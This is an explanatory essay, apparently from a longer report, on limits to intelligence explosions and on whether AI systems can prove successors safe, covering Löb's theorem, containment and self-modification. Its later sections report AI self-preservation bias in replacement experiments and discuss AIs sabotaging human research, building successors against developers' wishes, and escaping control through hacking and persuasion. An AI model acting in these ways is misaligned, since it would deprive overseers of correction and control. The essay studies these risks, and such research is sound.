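Alexander measures intelligence using ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω, ω + 1 and further ordinals. He represents ordinals with computer programs. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, and a program that prints only that program stands for 1. A program that prints the programs for all the whole numbers stands for ω. In general, a valid program prints only valid programs, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs. A machine's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than all those whose programs it knows to be valid. Alexander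 argues that this measures a real part of intelligence, because finding programs for much larger ordinals takes new ideas.

Suppose that a machine *X* creates a machine *Y*, knows *Y*'s code, and knows that everything *Y* believes is true. The proof that *X* is more intelligent than *Y* has three steps:

1. *X* can write a program, *P*, that prints every valid program that *Y* would ever name.
2. *X* knows that *P* is valid, because *Y* is never mistaken.
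3. *P* stands for an ordinal equal to *Y*'s intelligence, so *X*'s intelligence must be greater.

A decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps, so a line of machines that each created the next in this way would have to end. In an earlier paper, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), Alexander concludes only that an intelligence explosion is "not a foregone conclusion".

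The result has large gaps. Two machines could each write part of *Y* and keep it secret from the other, so that neither knew all the code. *Y* could also be much faster than *X* and better at practical problems, since the measure counts only what a machine would know if it had forever to think. Above all, no developer or AI system knows that everything a language model believes is true, and without that knowledge the proof does not apply. (The limits on proving that a successor is safe are a separate matter.)

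Alexander suggests that if people created only one such AI, his theorem would restrict what it could create. But the theorem would not stop people from building a better machine themselves. His scale also has no top, because no machine can recognise all the valid programs.

### What physics allows

These mathematical results assume unlimited time and memory, which no real machine has. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd describes an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that runs at the limits set by physics. It could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second on about 10^31 bits. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* explains that energy limits the speed. A system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second, where ħ is a constant of quantum physics. At that speed, the laptop would be at about a billion degrees.

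A memory of 10^31 bits has 2^(10^31) possible states. This number is finite, so there are only finitely many different machines of this size. On any measure that gives each machine a single score, at least one of them has the highest score, so physics sets an upper limit that the mathematics of unlimited computation does not.

But this does not help anyone find the best machine. The number of candidates has about 3 × 10^30 digits. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) quotes Lloyd's estimate that the whole universe may have performed no more than 10^120 operations so far. Even if each operation had tested a different machine, almost all the candidates would remain untested. Legg's short program, which can learn so many sequences, is impractical for similar reasons. To guess the next bit after only 100 bits, it might need about 6 × 10^60 steps, which would take the ultimate laptop nearly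 400 years at one step per operation.

A proof could make the search unnecessary, as it does for tic-tac-toe, but Legg shows that proof also has limits. For every *n*, there are predictors that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to *n* bits. Above some value of *n*, however, a given system of mathematical axioms cannot prove that any particular program is one of them. Legg puts this value at around 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters of text, and extends the limit to agents that learn from rewards. A developer that had built the best possible machine might therefore have no way to know it.

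A larger machine might also be more intelligent than the best possible machine of a smaller size. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a superintelligence with the resources of a galaxy might be more intelligent than one with only a single star, though the galaxy-scale one would take a very long time to build.

Progress could also stop far below these limits. Ord lists several possible reasons, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, training data, and the system that began the process. A developer could easily mistake such a stop for the highest possible level of intelligence. If progress ended because neural networks could not get any better, a rival with another kind of algorithm might still overtake the leading system.

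### Does each improvement get harder?

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) questions whether self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. It argues that this claim needs very strong evidence because it requires exceptionally fast growth to continue for a long time. World population also grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, but the United Nations now expects it to level off.

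Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, just as someone fishing in a pond catches the easy fish first. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Engineers doubled the capacity of computer hardware about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but their research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so the industry had to devote far more people and money to maintain that pace.

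The hardware example supports both sides. Ideas did get harder to find, but progress continued because the amount of research grew. AI could increase the amount of research again, since better AI software lets the same computers do more of it. Ord describes an economic model of this feedback. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software and computing power stays fixed, *A* grows at a rate proportional to

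*A*^(1 + λ − β).

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra researchers help, given that some duplicate each other's work. If λ is greater than β, the exponent is above 1 and growth becomes explosive. For example, if λ is 0.8, growth is explosive when β is 0.5 and slower than exponential when β is 1. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so Thorstad's evidence of diminishing returns does not show which one applies to AI.

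In this model, explosive growth reaches infinity within a finite time. Ord does not expect that to happen, because each round of improvement takes time. If the first round took two years and every later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. But if no round could take less than a week, at most 52 would fit into a year, and finitely many finite improvements never add up to infinity. Even if the rounds took 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on, infinitely many would not fit into a finite time, because that series has no finite total.

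Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, continue at a fast exponential rate, and then level off. This could still be dangerous, because if AI made research only ten times faster, developers would make a decade's progress every year.

Thorstad's evidence comes from research by people, and Ord's analysis is theoretical, so neither shows how quickly AI will improve once it does most of its own research. If Thorstad is right, people would have more time between one system and a much better one, but later systems could still overtake earlier ones. A slowdown also would not prove that a ceiling was near. Ord shows that returns measured over a limited range cannot establish whether growth will eventually explode, because faster growth later can make up for slow growth now.

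### When being surpassed would do no harm

Extra intelligence might also become less useful, even if developers could keep adding it. A superintelligence that played tic-tac-toe against a careful child would only draw. If the tasks that decide who controls the world similarly limited the advantage of extra intelligence, the system in control could be surpassed in intelligence without losing anything that mattered.

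There are some reasons to expect such limits. Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or the behaviour of other agents. It could also lose an unbalanced game, just as a perfect chess player who started without a queen could lose to a much weaker player. An older AI system with more computers might have a similar advantage over a more intelligent newer one.

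But small differences can matter a great deal when systems compete. Hutter suggests that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage could decide which ones survive or gain power. A medical system that cured 99.9 percent of patients would lose little if a rival cured 99.95 percent, but if two systems were competing for the same computers, they could not both win.

If the benefits of greater intelligence levelled off near the human level, people might be able to restrain any later system. Hutter doubts that people are so close to the limit, though he cannot rule it out. If the benefits levelled off far above the human level, an advanced AI system might be safe from its successors, but people would still depend on that system being aligned.

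### Intelligence may have no single scale

These arguments about a ceiling all assume that machines can be ranked by intelligence. Ord notes that researchers do not agree on what intelligence is, or on how to assign numbers to it even if they could agree on a ranking. Progress in computer chess, for example, looks steady in rating points, which use a logarithmic scale, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. METR's time horizon could become infinite for a model that did every task of the kind METR tests with perfect reliability, but another model might still be much better at other tasks. Alexander accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions and may have no single true measure.

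If so, there might be no most intelligent machine, even among finitely many. Suppose only three tasks matter, so that one machine supersedes another by being better at two of them.

| Machine | Research | Hacking | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| *B* | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| *C* | 1 | 2 | 3 |

*A* is better than *B* at research and persuasion, *B* is better than *C* at research and hacking, and *C* is better than *A* at hacking and persuasion. Each machine therefore supersedes one of the others and is superseded by the other. Adding up the scores doesn't produce a winner, since each machine totals 6. If one task were given more weight, the machine that was best at it would win.

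The lack of a single scale for intelligence does not make later systems less dangerous, since a system that was poor at research could still escape human control through hacking and persuasion. It might need far less than the highest possible level of those two abilities to do so.

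## Can an AI system prove that a more intelligent successor will be safe?

Even if intelligence has no upper limit, people might be safe if each AI system proved that its successor was safe before anybody ran it. System *A* would check *B*, *B* would check a still more intelligent system, *C*, and so on. People would have to verify only *A* and the method of proof, even if they could no longer understand the later systems.

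elifland and niplav, in *Successor alignment*, describe the task *A* would face as building a more capable successor that is aligned with *A* itself. A solution would help people only if *A* was aligned with them to begin with, since a misaligned system could use the same method to pass on its own aims. (Whether an AI system would want a successor at all is a separate question.)

### Trusting a system without predicting it

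*A* has to check *B* using general facts about how *B* works, because it cannot list everything *B* will do. If a chess player could work out every move of a stronger program, she could play those moves herself, and the program would not be stronger than she was. *A* faces the same limit in any task at which *B* is better.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this kind of trust Vingean reflection, which means trusting that a future system will use its intelligence to pursue one's goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do. People trust their future selves this way when they plan the drive to a new city but not each step they will take after they arrive. Standard decision theory handles this badly because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Such an agent could predict all of a rational successor's choices just from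 knowing that the successor was rational.

For example, *A* could read *B*'s code and confirm that *B* never acts until it has proved that the action is safe. If *A* also knew that *B*'s proofs were never wrong, it would know that all of *B*'s actions were safe without knowing what any of them were.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this plan in 2013. They called the agents "tiling agents" because each one approves a successor of its own design, forming a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* explains that each agent in their setting has to prove that creating its successor will achieve a fixed goal.

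Let the goal be safety, and suppose that *A* and *B* both use a proof system *T*. For any action that *B* might take, let *S* be the statement that the action is safe. *A* would like to reason as follows:

1. *B* will take the action only if *T* proves *S*.
2. If *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true.
3. Therefore, if *B* takes the action, it is safe.

The second step looks trivial, since nobody would use a proof system that they expected to prove falsehoods. But *A* acts only on proofs, so it has to prove this step within *T*. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows that *T* can prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*" only when *T* can already prove *S* itself. If □*S* means that *T* proves *S*, the theorem is

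□(□*S* → *S*) → □*S*.

*A* can therefore complete the second step only for actions that *T* proves safe anyway, and it would have to find those proofs one at a time. That defeats the purpose, because *A* cannot predict what *B* will do. Switching to a proof system that included the second step as a general principle for all of its own proofs would not solve this. If *S* were the statement that 0 = 1, such a system would prove that 0 = 1, and from that it could prove anything, including that every possible successor was safe.

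The proof of the theorem uses a sentence, *L*, that refers to itself: "If *T* proves this sentence, then *S*." It also needs *T* to meet three conditions, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists. *T* must be able to draw ordinary if-then inferences about what it can prove. Whenever *T* proves something, it must also be able to prove that it has done so, and it must know this fact about itself. The argument then runs:

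1. If *T* proves *L*, it also proves that it proves *L*. Together with *L*, this gives *S*. So if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *S*.
2. By assumption, if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true. So if *T* proves *L*, then *S* is true.
3. This is exactly what *L* states, so *T* has now proved *L*.
4. From steps 2 and 3, *S* follows.

*T* can carry out all four steps whether or not *B*'s action really is safe. A version of the theorem also holds for reasoners with limited time and memory, such as real computers. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that the same problem arises in the usual logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy.

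The theorem rules out one natural way for *A* to be certain that its successor is safe. It doesn't prevent *A* from building a safe successor, and it doesn't affect today's language models, which act without first proving that their actions are safe.

*A* could avoid the obstacle by trusting its successors without a proof, but this leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day. On Monday, it decides it can wait until Tuesday, because it trusts its later self to make sure the button gets pressed. On Tuesday, it reasons the same way about Wednesday. It never presses the button, although each day it believes the button will get pressed. A line of AI systems could put off a difficult safety check forever in the same way, with each one leaving it to a more intelligent successor.

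Proof-based agents can choose badly even when they are choosing only for themselves. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, and takes the $10 if it finds none. Consider the statement "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing." If the agent proved this, it would take the $5. The second part of the statement would then be true, because logic counts an if-then statement as true whenever its "if" clause is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem this means the agent can prove it. With enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5. An agent like this could reject a safe successor in favour of a worse one without making a logical error.

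### Partial remedies

A simple remedy is to give the successor a weaker proof system. Let *T*0 be ordinary arithmetic, let *T*1 be *T*0 plus the principle that whatever *T*0 proves is true, let *T*2 add the same principle about *T*1, and so on. An agent that uses *T*5 can trust a successor that uses *T*4. But the fifth successor in this line would use *T*0, and the line would have to stop there. A higher starting number only delays this. Extending the numbers with ordinals doesn't help, because a decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends. Alexander's lines of idealised machines end for the same reason. Each successor would also be able to prove less than its predecessor, even though it is meant to be more intelligent.

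*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. *A* then has the easier problem of deciding whether to accept a particular conclusion when *B* reaches it, rather than affirming in advance every judgement *B* might make. A system that improves itself could, for example, be allowed to rewrite the code that comes up with ideas but not the code that decides whether to act on them. The drawback is that the less intelligent system has to approve everything, and a developer in a hurry would be tempted to remove this requirement.

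*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle while giving a reasonable account of how people know and believe things. Since Löb's theorem follows from the three conditions and sentences like *L*, any such logic has to weaken at least one of these. An agent that used one of the new logics could reason about itself without contradiction, but it would still need other grounds for thinking a particular successor was safe.

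### Agents that reason with probabilities

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops the requirement of proof. It builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties trusts its later selves and so has no motive to change them.

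Common decision theories fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that is sure to pay can expect to gain $45. But once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, and an agent that follows a common decision theory refuses. It therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss so that it will pay. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells an agent to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance. An agent that follows this theory pays and has no need to rewrite itself.

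Demski and colleagues prove three results about agents of this kind. The first concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. For every plan in which the agent modifies itself, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without any modification. If only outward behaviour affects how well things go, the second plan is just as good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This result is easy to prove because the agent has settled every future choice in advance, which avoids the hard problem of trusting something it can't predict.

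The second result concerns an agent that makes each choice separately, as any real system must. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a green or a red button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably pressed red the first time, it presses red again and gets $5. It would do better to rewrite itself as an agent that always presses green. Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption and admit that this assumes most of what they want to show.

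Their third result replaces that assumption with several narrower ones. The agent knows which rule it will use to make later decisions but not what it will decide, which is much closer to *A*'s position. But each modification can change only one response to one situation and cannot trigger further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choices as accurately as if it already knew them. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

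They present these results as mathematical sketches and offer only conjectures about how to extend them to more realistic agents, which have not had time to work out all the consequences of their beliefs. They also expect some limits to remain. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

Even a perfect theorem of this kind would leave two gaps. An agent that does not strictly prefer to modify itself may still be indifferent, so it might drop a safety property by accident or because somebody asked it to. The theorem would also protect whatever goals the agent starts with, including bad ones.

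### Can one program check every other program?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no separate program can test every proposed successor for safety, which would rule out using one instead of having *A* trust *B*. Their proof uses the same fact that makes AIXI impossible to compute: no general method can tell whether any given program will ever stop. This is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that it cannot be solved.

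1. Suppose that a checker could decide, for every program and input, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program and write a new one that first runs the original in isolation and then, if the original stops, harms people.
3. The new program harms people exactly when the original program stops.
4. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

For example, the original program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stop if it finds one. Whether such a number exists is one of the oldest unsolved problems in mathematics, and the checker would have to solve it to decide whether the new program was dangerous.

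This is a case of Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. It states that no general method can decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to superintelligence, so people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* applies the theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input. After the argument appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* and drew press coverage, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They accept that no method can check every program but point out that developers need to check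 only particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers can also write programs in a form that makes them easier to verify, and they have proved that an operating system was correctly implemented.

Alfonseca and colleagues knew of such methods but thought them useless here. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements, works only for restricted kinds of programs and inputs, such as those that schedule trains. A machine meant to end epidemics or poverty has the state of the whole world as its input. CSER replies that even these problems are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which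 calculations to do, and developers could likewise design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs.

CSER has the stronger argument. The theorem applies to a checker that stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A checker that rejected everything it could not prove harmless would never allow a harmful program, provided its proofs were sound. It would also reject many harmless programs, but *A* needs to find only one successor design that is both useful and provably safe.

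Alfonseca and colleagues' comparison with "busy beavers" also shows how much can depend on the particular case. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify such programs. When they wrote in 2016, the best known program with five internal states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved that it was the busy beaver for that size. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that it was, but the problem remains open for six states.

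None of this shows that anyone can verify a superintelligence. CSER accepts that the consequences of complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk. Today's models are also very different from the programs that engineers verify. Training sets their internal numbers, so they contain no hand-written rules that engineers could check step by step in a proof.

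### What a proof leaves out

Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" aim to bring this kind of assurance to advanced systems. They typically combine a mathematical model of the world, a precise description of the outcomes that count as safe, and a verifier that checks whether, according to the model, the AI's plans lead only to those outcomes. The AI may have to supply the proof itself. Since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, people could use a simple verifier they understood to check a system far more intelligent than they are. If this worked, people would have good reason to trust *B* without understanding it.

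However, the guarantee would hold only if the model was accurate, which no proof can establish. A proof that a power station's control system never lets the reactor overheat might assume that a valve closes within two seconds of a command. If rust makes the valve stick, the reactor overheats even though the proof is valid. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues more generally that an agent that relies on proofs has to start with arbitrary assumptions about how likely different environments are and how reliable its own memory is, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates. If there is a 5 percent chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, even a flawless proof cannot guarantee an overall risk below 5 percent.

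A proof about software also assumes that the computer does what the code specifies. Demski and colleagues explicitly make this assumption and leave the hardware out of their analysis. An intelligent system might find ways to affect its own hardware that the people who wrote the model didn't anticipate.

The definition of safety may be harder to get right than the model. Engineers can state fairly exactly what an operating system should do, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm to people. Small mistakes in the definition also matter more as systems become more intelligent. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once somebody tries hard to score well on it. A definition might match people's wishes in every situation a weak system could bring about, but fail badly in the extreme situations only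 a powerful one could reach.

One way to reduce this danger is to limit how hard a system optimises. A quantiliser starts from a set of actions that people trust on average, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by how good they appear and picks at random from the top fraction, *f*. If the average error in the ranking is at most *c*, the system overestimates its chosen action by at most *c*/*f* on average. If *c* is 0.01, this limit is 0.1 when the system chooses from the top tenth and 1 when it chooses from the top hundredth. But quantilisers probably don't tile, because a quantiliser has no special reason to build another quantiliser. A developer could therefore prove in this way that *A* was safe and learn nothing about *B*.

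### How small errors can grow

Real AI systems will make mistakes, including mistakes about how to change themselves. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study how much damage such mistakes could do. They start from an earlier proof by Everitt and colleagues that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to modify itself, because it never chooses a change that would serve its current goals less well.

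In their model, an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and may replace its decision-making rule with another whenever it likes. It values a reward one step later at only γ times as much, where γ is less than 1, so the most that any future can be worth is 1/(1 − γ). The agent is slightly imperfect, in that its choices may cost it up to ε of this value. By step *t*, the expected loss from its changes to itself can be as large as

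min(ε/γ^(*t* − 1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The first term grows exponentially because of discounting. Viewed from the first step, a loss at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t* − 1) times its size, so an agent that tolerates small losses now will tolerate huge ones later. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the future can be worth at most 100. The agent could turn itself into one that behaves perfectly for 917 steps and then throws away all remaining value, because it would count that loss as less than 0.01 at the first step. If γ were 0.9 and ε were the same fraction of the maximum value, the total loss could come as early as step 89.

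Tětek and colleagues compare this with other flaws. The table gives their limits on the loss, out of a maximum of 100, when γ is 0.99 and the error is 0.01.

| Flaw | At step 1 | At step 501 | At step 918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse choices | 0.01 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Slightly wrong values | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

An error of 0.01 means something different in each row, so the pattern over time matters more than how the rows compare. Only imperfect choices get worse through self-modification. An agent with slightly wrong values or beliefs, but perfect judgement in acting on them, sees no reason to change them, so the errors stay the same size. The same is true of an agent that gives the future slightly too little weight. But an error that does not grow may still be very large. In the last row, the agent could lose almost everything from the start,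 although the true worst case may be only about half as bad.

These figures are limits on what could happen, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can change itself without restriction and that nobody ever corrects it. If people could inspect the agent every hundred steps and undo any harmful changes, the loss would have much less time to grow. Tětek and colleagues see their result as a reason to do more research on correction. But in their model, a system very close to perfect need not have successors that are also very close to perfect. A single small error at the start is enough to cause the loss, which makes this danger different from the risk that accumulates when each generation has its own small chance of failure.

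### Passing on a guarantee

A developer could also try to build the requirement into the systems themselves. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider such a rule for a narrower purpose. They ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to guarantee that American AI systems could not, or would not, help with such an attack. But a system that refused to help might still help build a successor that agreed to. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that system *n* should help create system *n* + 1 only if *n* + 1 will carry the guarantee too.

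The rule works like a proof by induction. If system 1 has the guarantee, and each system helps to build only successors that have it, then every system built with the help of the one before has it too. The guarantee must include the rule itself. Otherwise, system 2 would refuse to help with an attack but might help to build a system 3 that wouldn't refuse. Each system must also be able to tell whether its successor has the guarantee, and for a system that accepted only proofs, this would bring back the obstacle from Löb's theorem. A system that relied on tests instead could approve a successor by mistake, and the induction would then no longer cover that successor or any system after it.

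Patell and Guest have serious doubts about the rule. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse certain requests reliably, and users often find ways around the refusals. Making a refusal last through many generations of systems, each of which may work differently from the last, would presumably be even harder.

The rule also conflicts with keeping AI systems correctable. Many researchers think people must be able to change an AI system's goals to prevent accidents, and the rule deliberately makes one goal resistant to change. The more reliably the rule works, the harder it is to fix a mistake in the guarantee. If developers discovered a flaw after building system 5, for example, they would want a system 6 with a better guarantee, but system 5 would refuse to help them build it.

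Patell and Guest also worry that somebody could use the same technique to preserve bad principles. A method that made all future systems respect the sovereignty of states could also make them loyal to a dictator. Even people with good intentions might choose principles that their grandchildren would regret.

Developers could try to avoid both problems by making correctability the property that each system passes on to its successor. Demski and colleagues suggest that tiling theorems might eventually help, since a correctable system is one that trusts people, in the paper's sense of the word, and does not interfere when they try to modify it. People could then revise any principle that turned out to be mistaken. But whoever controlled the systems could also remove every other safeguard, so the guarantee would be only as strong as the institution in charge.

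An outsider would also find the rule hard to verify. A rival state would need to know that the systems it could see carried the guarantee, that there were no others in secret data centres, and that nobody had altered the systems after the inspection. Alteration is a risk because anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests.

Even if every system in a chain proved its successor safe, the proofs would cover only the systems in that chain, not systems that a rival developer built. A thief could also copy one of the models, retrain the copy so that the guarantee no longer held for it, and use it to build a successor, while every proof about the original models remained valid.

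## Would AI systems refuse to build their successors or resist being replaced?

An AI system might refuse to help build a successor if it could not prove that the successor would be safe. AI systems already do much of the work of developing new models, so widespread refusal would matter. Even a system with no concern for people might refuse, because a more intelligent AI could be as dangerous to it as to everyone else.

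### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib disputes the usual assumption that an AI able to improve itself would do so. The case for that assumption is that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, as *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* points out. Salib starts from three premises often used to argue that superintelligence threatens humanity: a highly capable system can have any goal, almost any goal gives it a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, and aligning it is hard. These premises apply whether a human or an AI builds the system, so an AI that built a more capable successor with different goals would create a competitor that might take its computers or destroy it.

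Salib writes about what AI systems "want" and "fear", but his argument requires only that they plan effectively towards goals and so act as if they had feelings.

Suppose people have trained an AI to make paper clips. It could train a successor on the same objective, but if that objective rewards a system only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two will compete for steel. The AI could instead have both share one reward, or it could retrain itself. Either way, it would face goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to value something that merely accompanied the reward during training. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting all the keys, although half were useless.

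The paper-clip AI may similarly have learned to value bending metal, while a successor with the same objective learns to value casting it. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original would see it as a dangerous failure. To pass on its actual values, the original would have to find them among billions of internal numbers. People face the same problem when they try to align AI with themselves.

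The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion with formal models. According to Salib, Gans assumed that an AI could improve itself only by creating specialised systems for gaining power, and that it could not solve the alignment problem. Salib tries to argue without either assumption.

### Which ability comes first

Salib argues that whether an AI would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk of self-improvement, improving itself, and aligning the improved system. The table gives his initial estimate of how dangerous each order would be for people.

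| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve itself | Low |
| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improves itself, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improves itself without pausing | High |
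| Align first, then the other two in either order | Improves itself without pausing | High |

Salib considers the first order by far the most likely because it runs from the easiest problem to the hardest. To improve itself deliberately, an AI needs advanced research skills as well as the understanding that a better system might have different goals. Alignment is harder still, since aligned systems are probably a small fraction of the capable systems somebody could build. He therefore predicts progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment turned out to be easy, the last row would be less alarming than it looks, because people would probably solve alignment soon too.

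So far, AI systems seem to be gaining these abilities in the order Salib expected. In 2024, GPT-4 could explain the risk but was not very good at AI research. Newer models do a good deal of AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. But a pause would also require a system to have lasting goals of its own, apply the argument about risk to those goals, and act on it against its developer's wishes.

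### Reasons to build a successor anyway

Developers rarely need to ask a model to build its successor, because they can divide the job into small tasks. A model told to speed up a piece of code will usually test the new version to confirm that the results still match, but it is unlikely to check whether the code will help train a rival. Salib accepts that people could improve AI using narrow systems that are unaware of their own goals, and he calls this a serious danger. He doesn't count it as self-improvement, but it would still produce a successor.

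Systems that cooperated could also replace those that refused. If 100 AI systems each had an independent 99 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all would refuse would be about 37 percent. A developer whose model refused could retrain it or use another one, so the models that stayed in use would tend to be those that cooperated.

Salib expects AI systems to coordinate better than people do, because they might show each other their code or infer what an exact copy of themselves would do, and because only a few of them may be able to improve themselves at first. He suggests that they might even sabotage human research by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. Developers tend to stop running obsolete models, which would give the systems an extra motive.

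But the threat of retirement could also give an AI a reason to build a successor. Let *q* be the chance that its developer will otherwise replace it with a system that doesn't share its goals. Let *p* be the chance that a successor of its own design would share them, and suppose that this successor would be *k* times as good at achieving them. If a successor with other goals is worth nothing to the AI, and the developer would not replace the AI's own successor, then building one pays when

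*pk* > 1 − *q*.

If *k* is 2, *p* has to be above 50 percent when the AI faces no threat of replacement, but only above 5 percent when replacement is 90 percent likely. An AI that expected to be replaced within months might therefore accept a risk that would be foolish for one that could continue indefinitely.

An AI might also find alignment easier than people do. Salib argues that it would be roughly as hard for an AI, but his main examples involve training a successor with rewards. An AI could perhaps run experiments on thousands of copies of itself, or adjust its own weights slightly and test the result after each change. Its goals might also be simpler than human ones. None of this would remove the risk, but the AI would only need to reduce it enough to make a successor worthwhile.

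Some kinds of self-improvement seem unlikely to change an AI's goals. People take stimulants and practise their reasoning without much fear of acquiring alien values. An AI could move to faster computers, connect itself to better tools, or run temporary copies and delete them after each task. Salib replies that making better hardware might require a chip factory, which people could notice, and that running much faster could itself alter an AI's priorities. Copies could become competitors if each valued only its own achievements. These are good reasons for an AI to be careful, but it could start with small changes, use what it gained to solve harder problems, and then might pass the level at which Salib expects progress to stop.

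### Experiments on replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour whichever system they are playing. It used 1,000 generated scenarios about whether to replace an existing AI system with a candidate that scored up to five percentage points higher on average in tests. Each of 23 models judged the scenarios twice, once as the existing system and once as the candidate. The test scores were the same both times, so a model that judged only by the evidence would make the same recommendation in both roles.

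The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the existing system when it played that system, but recommended replacing it when it played the proposed replacement. The rate exceeded 40 percent for 13 of the 23 models. It was 77.7 percent for a version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast that does not reason before answering, 61.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models often cited switching costs that the scenario had not mentioned when they played the existing system, but dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement.

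A model that chose at random would favor its own side in both roles 25 percent of the time, so the lower rates are not evidence of bias by themselves. But it would vote against its own side in both roles just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found that this was extremely rare. They also asked models to judge the systems as outsiders. When the candidate was only slightly better, the outsiders often kept the existing system too. As the gap grew, they switched to the candidate, while the most biased models still defended the existing system when assigned its role. This difference is stronger evidence of bias, though a model might defend its side only because it treats the prompt as role-play.

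Small changes in the instructions could make a large difference. The table shows the self-preservation rate for two versions of Qwen3-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One version reasons at length before it answers.

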